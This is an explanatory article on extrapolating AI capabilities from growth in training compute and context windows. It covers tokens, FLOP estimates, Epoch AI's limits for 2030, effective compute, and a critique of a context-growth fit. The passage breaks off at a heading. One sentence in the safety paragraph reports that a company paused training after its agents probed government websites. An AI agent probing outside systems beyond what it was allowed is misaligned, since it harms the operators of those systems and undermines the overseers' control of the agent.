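# Extrapolating AI capabilities from growth in compute and context length

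## Tokens, context windows, compute and tenfold steps

A large language model is a program that produces text in small pieces, predicting each one from the text before it. To forecast what these models will do some years from now, people often start from quantities that developers control and that have grown fairly steadily. Two such quantities are the amount of arithmetic used to train a model and the amount of text a model can take in at once. Both have grown so fast that people count the growth in factors of ten, or orders of magnitude. Forecasters note roughly how many months each tenfold increase has taken and that models improved with each one, then infer that one or two more should bring a particular new ability. Judging such an argument requires a few technical terms and a little arithmetic with logarithms.

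### Tokens

Language models process text as tokens. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into chunks from a fixed list and replaces each chunk with a number. A chunk can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* gives the example "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please," which GPT-4's tokenizer turns into 13 tokens, one for each of the eleven words and one each for the comma and the full stop. Longer and rarer words break into several tokens, so ordinary English averages more tokens per word than this sentence does. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the usual rule of thumb for English, about four characters or three-quarters of a word per token, with a warning that other languages have different ratios.

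The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Anthropic's *Models overview*, a reference page for its Claude models, equates 1 million tokens with about 750,000 words for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only about 555,000 for Claude Opus 4.7, which has a newer tokenizer. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that the same input can produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. Two models with the same context limit in tokens can therefore differ by a quarter in the text they hold. This hardly matters over tenfold steps, since a factor of 1.35 is about an eighth of an order of magnitude, but it matters a good deal when comparing two models' prices per token.

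### Weights and context

A model can draw on two stores of information. One is its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts them over a huge body of text until the model predicts that text well. The developer normally leaves the weights fixed after training, and they are the same for every user. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* uses the term "parametric memory" for the facts a model can reproduce from its weights alone, and describes them as a side-effect of learning to predict text.

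The other store is the context, which is everything in the current request. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory. An ordinary chat does not change the weights, so the application resends the earlier messages and answers with each new message. Products that seem to remember a user between conversations mostly do it by saving notes to a file and inserting them at the start of the next conversation.

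The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts in one request, as stated by its maker. Besides the user's messages, it holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model can call, images, search results and earlier answers. The answer in progress also counts, as do the reasoning tokens that many current models generate before a visible answer. A Claude model with a window of 1 million tokens can write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply, and those count towards the million. Agents, which are models that work through a task in a loop of tool calls, fill a window much faster than people who chat. When a long session nears the limit, the software can have the model summarise the history and then continue from the summary alone. This process, called compaction, loses some detail.

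Developers state the longest input a model accepts, but the model may not be able to use all of it well. Anthropic's documentation warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows. Researchers therefore also use the term "effective context length" for the longest input at which a model still does a given task at a given accuracy. This length varies by task. A model may find one odd sentence in a very long text but fail to compare two arguments in a text a small fraction as long.

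### Attention, prefill and decode

Attention is the operation that relates each token to the tokens before it. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The better the match, the more the earlier token's value contributes to the current token's representation. This is how information about "Anna" and "the nurse" can reach the word "she" in "Anna thanked the nurse because she had stayed late". The model repeats this process in dozens of successive layers, with several comparisons running in parallel in each layer.

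A language model compares each token with every earlier one, so computation grows faster than the length of the text. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the 101st token takes 100 comparisons and the 1,001st takes 1,000, so a session ten times as long needs about 100 times the computing power. That ratio is right for the comparisons themselves, which number about half a million in a text of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million in one of 10,000. The model also passes each token through its weights, and this work grows only in proportion to length. A tenfold increase in length therefore raises total computation by a factor between 10 and 100, which is closer to 100 the longer the text already is.

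The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in the chips' memory instead of recalculating them for each new token. This store is called the KV cache. The chip research centre imec explains in *What is your GPU* that nobody runs a model without one, because the chips would keep repeating the same calculations, which would make the model far too slow. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI puts it at about 280 megabytes per user for an input of 8,000 tokens to Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights are public.

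Running a model has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the weights and the cache from memory again at each step. According to Epoch AI's model of the process, arithmetic speed limits prefill and data transfer speed limits decode. A user waits through prefill before the first word appears, then sees words appear at the speed of decode.

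### Training compute and inference compute

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers with a decimal point. Total computation is measured in FLOP and chip speed in FLOP per second, and the two units are easy to confuse in print.

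Training compute is the total FLOP that goes into training a model. Developers often keep the figure to themselves, and outsiders then have two main ways to estimate it, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out. They can count operations. To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. The rule that follows is

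training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where repeated passes over the same text count each time. A model of 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The other way is to start from the hardware. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of work on a chip that can do 125 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at 30% of that peak, the total was 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

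Epoch AI counts about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the original transformer of 2017, the design from which today's language models descend. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI notes in its work on counting such models. That is about six tenfold steps higher.

Individual estimates of training compute can be far off. Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a 90% interval, which spans a factor of 3 either way for entries it labels confident, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones. Its figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports. When almost nothing about a model is public, Epoch AI infers the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. It advises leaving these entries out of any study of how compute relates to scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

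Inference compute is the compute used to run a finished model. The rule is 2 FLOP per parameter per token, plus attention, counting only the parameters used for that token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6, for example, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. A request to it with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP before attention, so about 17 billion such requests take 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer trains a model once but runs it for every request, so a longer context adds compute each time.

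### From a trend to a forecast

Suppose a quantity grows by a factor g each year. After t years it has grown by g multiplied by itself t times, and on an ordinary chart the curve soon shoots off the page. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal factors, the same growth is a straight line:

log₁₀ Q(t) = log₁₀ Q(0) + t × log₁₀ g.

The slope, log₁₀ g, is the number of orders of magnitude per year. Its reciprocal, 1/log₁₀ g, is the number of years per tenfold step. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.301, the doubling time is 0.301/log₁₀ g years, and a tenfold step is always about 3.3 doublings.

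| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Years per tenfold step | Years per hundredfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 6.8 months | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 6.0 months | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 2.4 months | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The first growth factor is Epoch AI's estimate for the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size. The factors 4 and 5 are typical estimates for the training compute of leading models, and 30 is a published figure for the longest context windows.

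Epoch AI derived the last of these numbers from the context windows of 123 models released between May 2023 and June 2025. It kept the models whose windows were among the ten longest on their release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length against date. The slope corresponded to growth of 30 times a year. To test how much this depended on the particular models in the sample, Epoch AI redrew the sample at random 1,000 times and refitted the line each time. The growth rate was between 10 and 50 times a year in 90% of the refits.

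That interval spans only 1.0 to 0.6 years per tenfold step, but over three years its ends give a thousandfold and a 125,000-fold increase, more than two orders of magnitude apart. It also covers only the uncertainty about the slope during those two years, not whether the line will stay straight, which is usually what a forecaster most needs to know. Errors in single data points matter less. At growth of 5 times a year, an estimate of training compute that is ten times too high moves a model 1.4 years along the trend, and a few errors of that size have little effect on a line fitted to many models unless they are all in the same direction.

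### A scale of familiar sizes

Epoch AI converts documents to tokens by assuming 4/3 tokens per word, 250 to 500 words per page and 10 tokens per line of code. Its *The huge potential implications of long context inference* also covers less common inputs, such as screen recordings at two images per second and 250 tokens per image.

| Material | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| One page of prose | 330–670 |
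| One research paper | 10,000 |
| A short novel (the first *Harry Potter*, 75,000 words) | 100,000 |
| 10,000 lines of code | 100,000 |
| *Moby-Dick* | 330,000 |
| Half an hour of screen recording | 1 million |
| A year of one person's reading and thinking | 35 million |
| Eight months of continuous screen recording | 10 billion |

The figure for *Moby-Dick* is based on Anthropic's remark that a million tokens is about three copies of the book. The estimate for a year of reading and thinking assumes that people think as fast as they talk, so it is accurate to within a factor of a few at best.

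Conversions for code are even less precise. A million tokens is 100,000 lines by Epoch AI's rule, 50,000 according to Google's developer guide *Long context*, and 30,000 according to a Google page for the general public about its Gemini app. The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, a gap of about half a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. Most requests are far shorter than a million tokens. Epoch AI cites usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, in which the average request had about 6,000 tokens of input. For coding agents, the average was around 25,000.

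### Growth, capability and use

Whether compute and context length will keep growing depends on chips, electricity, money and engineering. The evidence includes past growth and estimates of what the next tenfold step would cost.

The link between training compute and capability is fairly well documented. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because it correlates with benchmark scores. Researchers express such links as scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data, compute or context. Another measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The link between context window length and capability is much weaker. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, accepts 10 million tokens, but Epoch AI estimates from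 two reading tests that its accuracy fell below 80% at about 460 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a window a tenth as long, yet its accuracy stayed above 80% up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Epoch AI had to extrapolate part of that result beyond the longest inputs in one of the tests.

Even if a model made full use of a longer window, it would still be unclear what the extra length is good for. A step from 1 million to 10 million tokens lengthens the screen recording in the table from half an hour to nearly six hours. That calculation doesn't show whether a model could learn anything about a job from those six hours that it couldn't learn from a good page of notes.

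## Training compute: the record and the room left to 2030

Most forecasters start with OpenAI's early GPT models, each of which took roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before. OpenAI published GPT-3's size (175 billion parameters) and training data (300 billion tokens), so its training compute can be calculated directly, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. The largest runs with a public estimate since then belong to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

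| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Tenfold steps above GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 × 10²¹ | 0 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 |
| Grok 3 | early 2025 | a few times 10²⁶ | just over 5 |
| Grok 4 | mid-2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 |

The growth rate depends considerably on which two models are compared. GPT-3 used about 160 times as much training compute as GPT-2 and came out little more than a year later. Training compute then grew by a factor of 4.4 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 4.0 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

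Fitting a line to many models avoids this problem. In 2024 Epoch AI fitted the trend separately for notable models, frontier models, the top language models and the top models of leading companies, and found that training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year in each group. A later estimate for frontier language models is about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4 times a year. These close results are weaker evidence than several independent measurements would be, because they come from one organisation and largely from one database. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, the trend as it stood in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably accurately, which is better evidence that the trend is reliable.

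The largest part of the growth came from using more chips at once. Epoch AI found that this accounted for about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models at any time, and closer to half among the five largest. Longer training runs contributed about a third, and faster chips the rest.

### How good the estimates are

The estimate for Grok 4 starts from the hardware, and Epoch AI warns that it rests largely on public statements by xAI, "which are often vague". The method also works in reverse. Epoch AI converts a FLOP total to chip-hours, and from there to dollars, with

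chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600),

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training actually achieves. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 350 million H100-hours, or nearly five months on 100,000 chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of the run at around $500 million, which implies about $1.40 per chip-hour. None of this proves the estimate, but the pieces fit one another.

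There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the data on such models as limited from early 2025 onwards. Extending the trend to the present therefore means extrapolating over more than a year without measurements from outside the companies. The companies' total compute is better documented, but it only sets an upper limit on what they could have used for one training run.

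### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

Another hundredfold increase would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a million times GPT-2's training compute, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) explains the difference by how developers divide training between two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until about September 2024, most language models got 100 times more pretraining than post-training. New methods for reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining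 roughly tenfold and still reach the same performance. Epoch AI illustrates this by comparing a budget of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training with one of $20 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. It calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data and says that it varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, more chips to run them on, and more good training problems, at a time when Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

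Developers cannot repeat such a saving for long. By one estimate, they can scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Tripling post-training compute would then double total training compute, and each further tripling would multiply the total by a factor closer to three. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again, with GPT-6 using more than GPT-4.5. There is no public figure for GPT-6 against which to test that forecast.

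The largest training runs and the best models have followed different trends in compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest runs grew by about 5 times a year, but most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals. Forecasting capability from the size of the largest run assumes that the two move together. Most computing also happens outside the final training run. In 2024 most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, and its spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025, when it released the smaller GPT-5. It is also unclear whether the compute behind a large model should count towards a small model trained on text the large one generated.

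### Four limits on a run in 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run would be feasible by 2030. It considered four possible limits: electrical power, chips, data and latency. For each it projected the supply, estimated the share that one developer could secure, and calculated the largest run that this share would allow. Most of the inputs are ranges, some from industry forecasts and some from the researchers' own guesses. Epoch ran a simulation that drew values from these ranges many times, with related inputs, such as growth in power and chip production, tending to rise and fall together.

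| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking the four limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, with power the tightest constraint and chips the next. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, the same ratio as between GPT-4 and GPT-2. It would also match the trend, since the largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of growth at 4 times a year brings that to 2 × 10²⁹. This is a central estimate, and the feasible size could be much smaller, because the low ends of the ranges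 for power, chips and data all fall below it, with power's lower by a factor of ten or more.

**Power.** Epoch AI based its estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power needed again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

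To see whether one company could get that much power, Epoch AI projected that US data-centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and subtracted 60 GW for uses other than AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run, which gives about 8 GW. It would probably have to spread the run over several sites, since few places can supply more than 5 GW. Power stations are affordable compared with the chips, but the grid causes delays. A transmission line takes about ten years, and the average wait for a new connection had reached five years.

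**Chips.** A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, meaning chips of any kind with the combined computing speed of that many H100s. If one laboratory can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach about 100 million. Epoch AI saw two bottlenecks in production, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging step that joins this memory to the processor. Makers of the memory, which consists of stacked chips that feed data to the processor, had nearly sold out until 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does the packaging for Nvidia. Epoch AI expected chip output to grow by 30% to 100% a year within these limits.

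**Data.** The required amount of text follows from a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, after a DeepMind model, by which a given amount of compute goes furthest with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Combined with the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this means

training compute ≈ 0.3 × (training tokens)².

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then need about 820 trillion tokens and a model with 41 trillion parameters. The largest known datasets in 2024 had 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion and would grow by half by 2030, so text alone would fall a little short even if all of it were worth training on. Epoch AI made up the difference with images and video, which add about 400 trillion tokens if each image and each second of video counts as 22. That conversion is uncertain, with plausible values from 2 to 290, which largely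 explains why the range for data spans more than three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which is text generated by models to train other models. Synthetic data could remove the limit, but the evidence was mixed.

**Latency.** A model adjusts its weights after each batch of training data, so it has to process the batches in sequence. However many chips there are, each batch takes at least as long as signals need to pass through all the layers and back. Epoch AI counted eight matrix multiplications per layer for the round trip, at 13.7 microseconds each within one server, or about 110 microseconds per layer, and more when signals travel between servers. Larger models take longer to train because they have more layers and, by the Chinchilla rule, need more data. Bigger batches help, but only up to a critical size, beyond which the model learns little more from each one.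 For a run of under nine months, the latency limit is 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or higher, well above the other limits.

### From Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹

The feasible run would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4 (2 × 10²⁹ ÷ 5 × 10²⁶). If training compute grows fivefold each year, that increase takes log 400 ÷ log 5 = 3.7 years. If it grows fourfold, the increase takes 4.3 years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the run would come in spring 2029 at the faster rate or late 2029 at the slower one.

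These dates assume that runs keep getting longer, which they may not. Chips and methods keep improving, so a developer who starts a very long run risks being overtaken by one who starts later. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers runs of much more than a year unlikely, and *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier runs have already settled at around two months. Run length has been growing by about 1.4 times a year. Without that increase, training compute would grow 3.4 times a year instead of 4.8, and the 2.6 steps would take 4.9 years, until the middle of 2030. If longer runs account for a third of past growth, growth without them would be closer to 2.8 times a year, and the date would move to 2031.

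Shorter runs also need more power. The 6 GW figure in the 2024 study is based on a threefold increase in duration, and without that increase the same run would need about 17 GW.

*AI in 2030* extends a trend of 4 to 5 times growth a year to reach 10²⁹ FLOP, half the 2024 study's figure. It describes this as 1,000 times the compute of "today's largest models", although Grok 4 used only 200 times less. It estimates that the largest runs will need about 10 GW of power by 2030, compared with 6 GW in the 2024 study. It also says that public human-written text could plausibly run out before 2027. Like the 2024 study, it suggests filling the gap with images, audio and video, but it adds synthetic data, which the 2024 study left out of its estimate.

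Growth in training compute might slow around 2029. According to the newer report, a single frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it was under way, and that capacity was growing by 2.3 times a year. The compute used in frontier runs was growing by about twice that factor, so a run's share of capacity doubles every year. The 2024 study assumed that one run could use at most about a quarter of the total. At this rate, the share would reach that limit in three to four years, and the largest run could then grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips.

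### Sites, chips and power in late 2026

The largest single AI data centre held 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the largest in May 2026 held 760,000. Epoch AI estimates that the record doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3 times a year. The largest known plan is for 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion site by the start of 2028. This is somewhat below the roughly 5 million that the trend from May 2026 would give by then, though there is still time for other plans. Both figures are far below the 20 million that the 2030 run needs.

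Developers will therefore have to train across several sites, and they have already begun to. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the model. This supports one of the less certain assumptions of the 2024 study, but it does not show that training across sites works over thousands of kilometres, or with twenty million chips.

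The supply of chips has grown within the projected range. If the number of chips made rises by 30% to 100% a year, and each chip's speed rises by the 44% a year that Epoch AI assumed, the computing power added each year grows by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9. The actual factor has been about 2.5 since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips. Memory and packaging have evidently not held growth below the range so far. Demand has still exceeded supply, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

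By the end of 2025, customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, triple the total a year earlier. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million around the middle of 2027. If that growth continues, the chips for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably exist well before 2030, but it is unclear whether one company could devote a fifth of those 100 million to a single run for months.

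The outlook for power also looks better than it did in 2024, if companies' plans hold. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and it internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The 2024 study projected that the best-supplied company would have about 10 GW in 2030. The power record for a single site has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the computing record because newer chips do more computation per watt.

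AI laboratories already have far more compute than any known training run has used. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it had used them all for one 100-day run at 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twelve times as much as Grok 4. This is an upper bound, because OpenAI also had to serve users and run experiments. Still, the lack of a known run above 10²⁷ FLOP is due more to how companies chose to use their chips, and perhaps to what they chose to disclose, than to a shortage of hardware.

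Some of those choices now concern safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Later in September, the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a month's delay leaves it about 0.06 orders of magnitude lower than it would have been. A pause would have to last most of a year and hold back every leading laboratory to be distinguishable from errors in the estimates.

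### Who pays

Epoch AI said in 2024 that its study did not cover whether anyone would pay for such a run. Supply and willingness to pay affect each other, since companies order chips and power stations only if they expect to earn the money back, but a projection of supply can't show whether anyone would pay for the run.

Two ways of projecting the cost of a training run with 400 times Grok 4's compute give very different figures. One is to extend the trend in amortised cost, which counts energy, staff and only the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that this cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 for the largest models. At that rate, Grok 4's $500 million would grow to about $13 billion in 3.7 years. The other is to start from chip prices. Chips have been giving about 30% more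 computation per dollar each year, so 400 times the compute would cost 150 times as much, or $75 billion. I would not put much weight on either figure, because the first assumes that costs keep growing much more slowly than compute and the second ignores savings from lower-precision arithmetic.

The purchase price of the whole cluster is higher still, and can be estimated from recent deals. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed about $35 billion of debt for just over 1 GW of Google's TPU chips for Anthropic, and another $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of data centres to house such systems. Chips and data centres together therefore cost roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the 6 to 10 GW in the two studies would cost $270 billion to $450 billion, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of "hundreds of billions".

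Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced this programme, so lenders were relying on its revenue to grow. Broadcom, which sells the chips, reduced their risk by promising to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors in the main part of that debt accepted 5.75% interest, while those without Broadcom's promise, who are also repaid after the others, asked for 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This is one company's experience in a good year for AI revenue, and its suppliers profit from every chip installed.

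Total spending is harder to extend. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five biggest companies' spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

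So far these two have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, of which they held 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, quadrupling their compute each year would require world spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Its two earlier feasibility studies examined whether the trend can continue to 2030, and this later analysis suggests that there may not be enough money to continue it much beyond then.

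### Effective compute

Developers also learn to do more with the same computation. Better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods all reduce the FLOP needed for a given level of performance. Forecasters often combine this with the growth in hardware in a single quantity,

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency,

where efficiency is 1 in some base year. If a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of last year's FLOP, efficiency has tripled, and a run of the same physical size counts for three times as much.

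Annual growth rates multiply in the same way, so the efficiency estimate matters as much as the hardware trend. Published estimates include about 3 times a year, about 6, and between 16 and 60. Here is what each does to the 3.7 years in which physical compute grows 400-fold at 5 times a year:

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Months per tenfold step | Tenfold steps in 3.7 years |
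|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 17 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 30 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 80 | 6 | 7.1 |
| 60 | 300 | 5 | 9.2 |

The highest estimate is about 70,000 times the lowest, a gap of 4.8 orders of magnitude. The whole physical increase is only about 400-fold, or 2.6 orders of magnitude. Research on power stations and memory chips narrows the estimate of the better-known of the two factors.

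The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things. Some measure the drop in compute needed to predict text equally well, which mostly captures improvements in pretraining. Others measure the drop in compute needed to match last year's best benchmark scores, which also captures gains from post-training and any help from training on a stronger model's output. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the switch to reasoning models alone was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, so an estimate that spans the switch will be high. It isn't obvious that another gain of that size will come in the next few years.

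Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency is also questionable. Reproducing an existing result with less compute does not prove that the same saving applies to a training run larger than any before it, which is the case that matters for forecasting the frontier. The two factors also may not be independent. *AI in 2030* cites some evidence that researchers need growing amounts of compute to find better algorithms. If so, slower hardware growth would also slow efficiency gains. Under the highest estimate, effective compute grows 400-fold in a little over a year. By August 2026, the best models should therefore have been further ahead of Grok 4 than GPT-4 was of GPT-3, a gap of about 65-fold in physical compute. Checking whether this happened would test the estimate before anyone uses it for 2030.

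Effective compute is an input, so predicting capabilities from it requires a further assumption. When Epoch AI wrote that the decade might end with advances as drastic as those between GPT-2 and GPT-4, it assumed that another 10,000-fold increase would improve capabilities about as much as the last one did.

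## Context windows: the record and a failed extrapolation

Context windows have a shorter and much less regular history than training compute, where the trend has held for more than a decade. In 2018, GPT-1 accepted 512 tokens, about a page of prose. A few developers now claim windows of 10 million tokens.

| Date | Model | Window (tokens) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 512 | – |
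| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 | 2 |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 4,096 | 2 |
| first half of 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192 or 32,768 | 2 or 8 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 | 3 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 2 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, limited preview | 1 million | 5 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 2 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | 5 |

The context window grew eightfold in four years, from GPT-1 to GPT-3.5. It then grew about 60-fold in eleven months, from the longer version of GPT-4 to the release of Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2 million tokens. Google made most of its own increase in one step. According to Google's *What is a long context window?*, Gemini could process 32,000 tokens before version 1.5 Pro raised the limit to 1 million.

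Context windows reported in research were longer than those in products. When Google announced Gemini 1.5, it planned 128,000 tokens for the general release but also reported promising results at 10 million (Willison, 2024). Six months later, the start-up Magic said it had trained a model, LTM-2-mini, for 100 million tokens, enough for about 750 novels (Willison, 2024). LTM-2-mini is not in Epoch AI's mid-2025 table of 123 models.

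### How the fit reached 30 times a year

Epoch AI's growth rate of 30 times a year comes from the steep part of this history. The fit to windows among the ten longest at release has an R² of 0.76, which means that release date accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the logarithm of window length. In the table, 38 models meet the ten-longest rule. Refitting the line to their rounded windows gives the same R² and a growth rate closer to 26 times a year:

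window ≈ 125,000 × 26^(years since late March 2024).

The difference between 26 and 30 is small compared with the 90% interval of 10 to 50.

The ten-longest rule makes the line rise faster than the record. The data begin in May 2023 with so few models that every new one qualified. Llama 2, with 4,000 tokens, counts as a frontier model even though Claude 2 had come out a week earlier with 100,000. By late February 2025, even a window of 1 million tokens was too short to qualify, so the line moves from ordinary models to exceptional ones. The longest window grew by a factor of 14 a year from Claude 2 to Llama 4 Scout, which is inside the interval but near its lower end.

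The data points are also not fully independent. Eleven of the 38 models have windows of 1 million tokens or more, and nine of those eleven are versions of Gemini. The upper end of the line thus depends largely on a few decisions at Google, but the regression treats the nine models as independent. Epoch AI got its interval by resampling the models at random, which can't show what the trend would have been if Google had decided differently.

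Without Llama 4 Scout, the line still rises about 23-fold a year. But of the eleven frontier models released after Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, only Scout has a context window above 2 million tokens. The record therefore rose only once in the last year of the data, and a straight line fitted to the full two years hid this slowdown.

### One doubling a year

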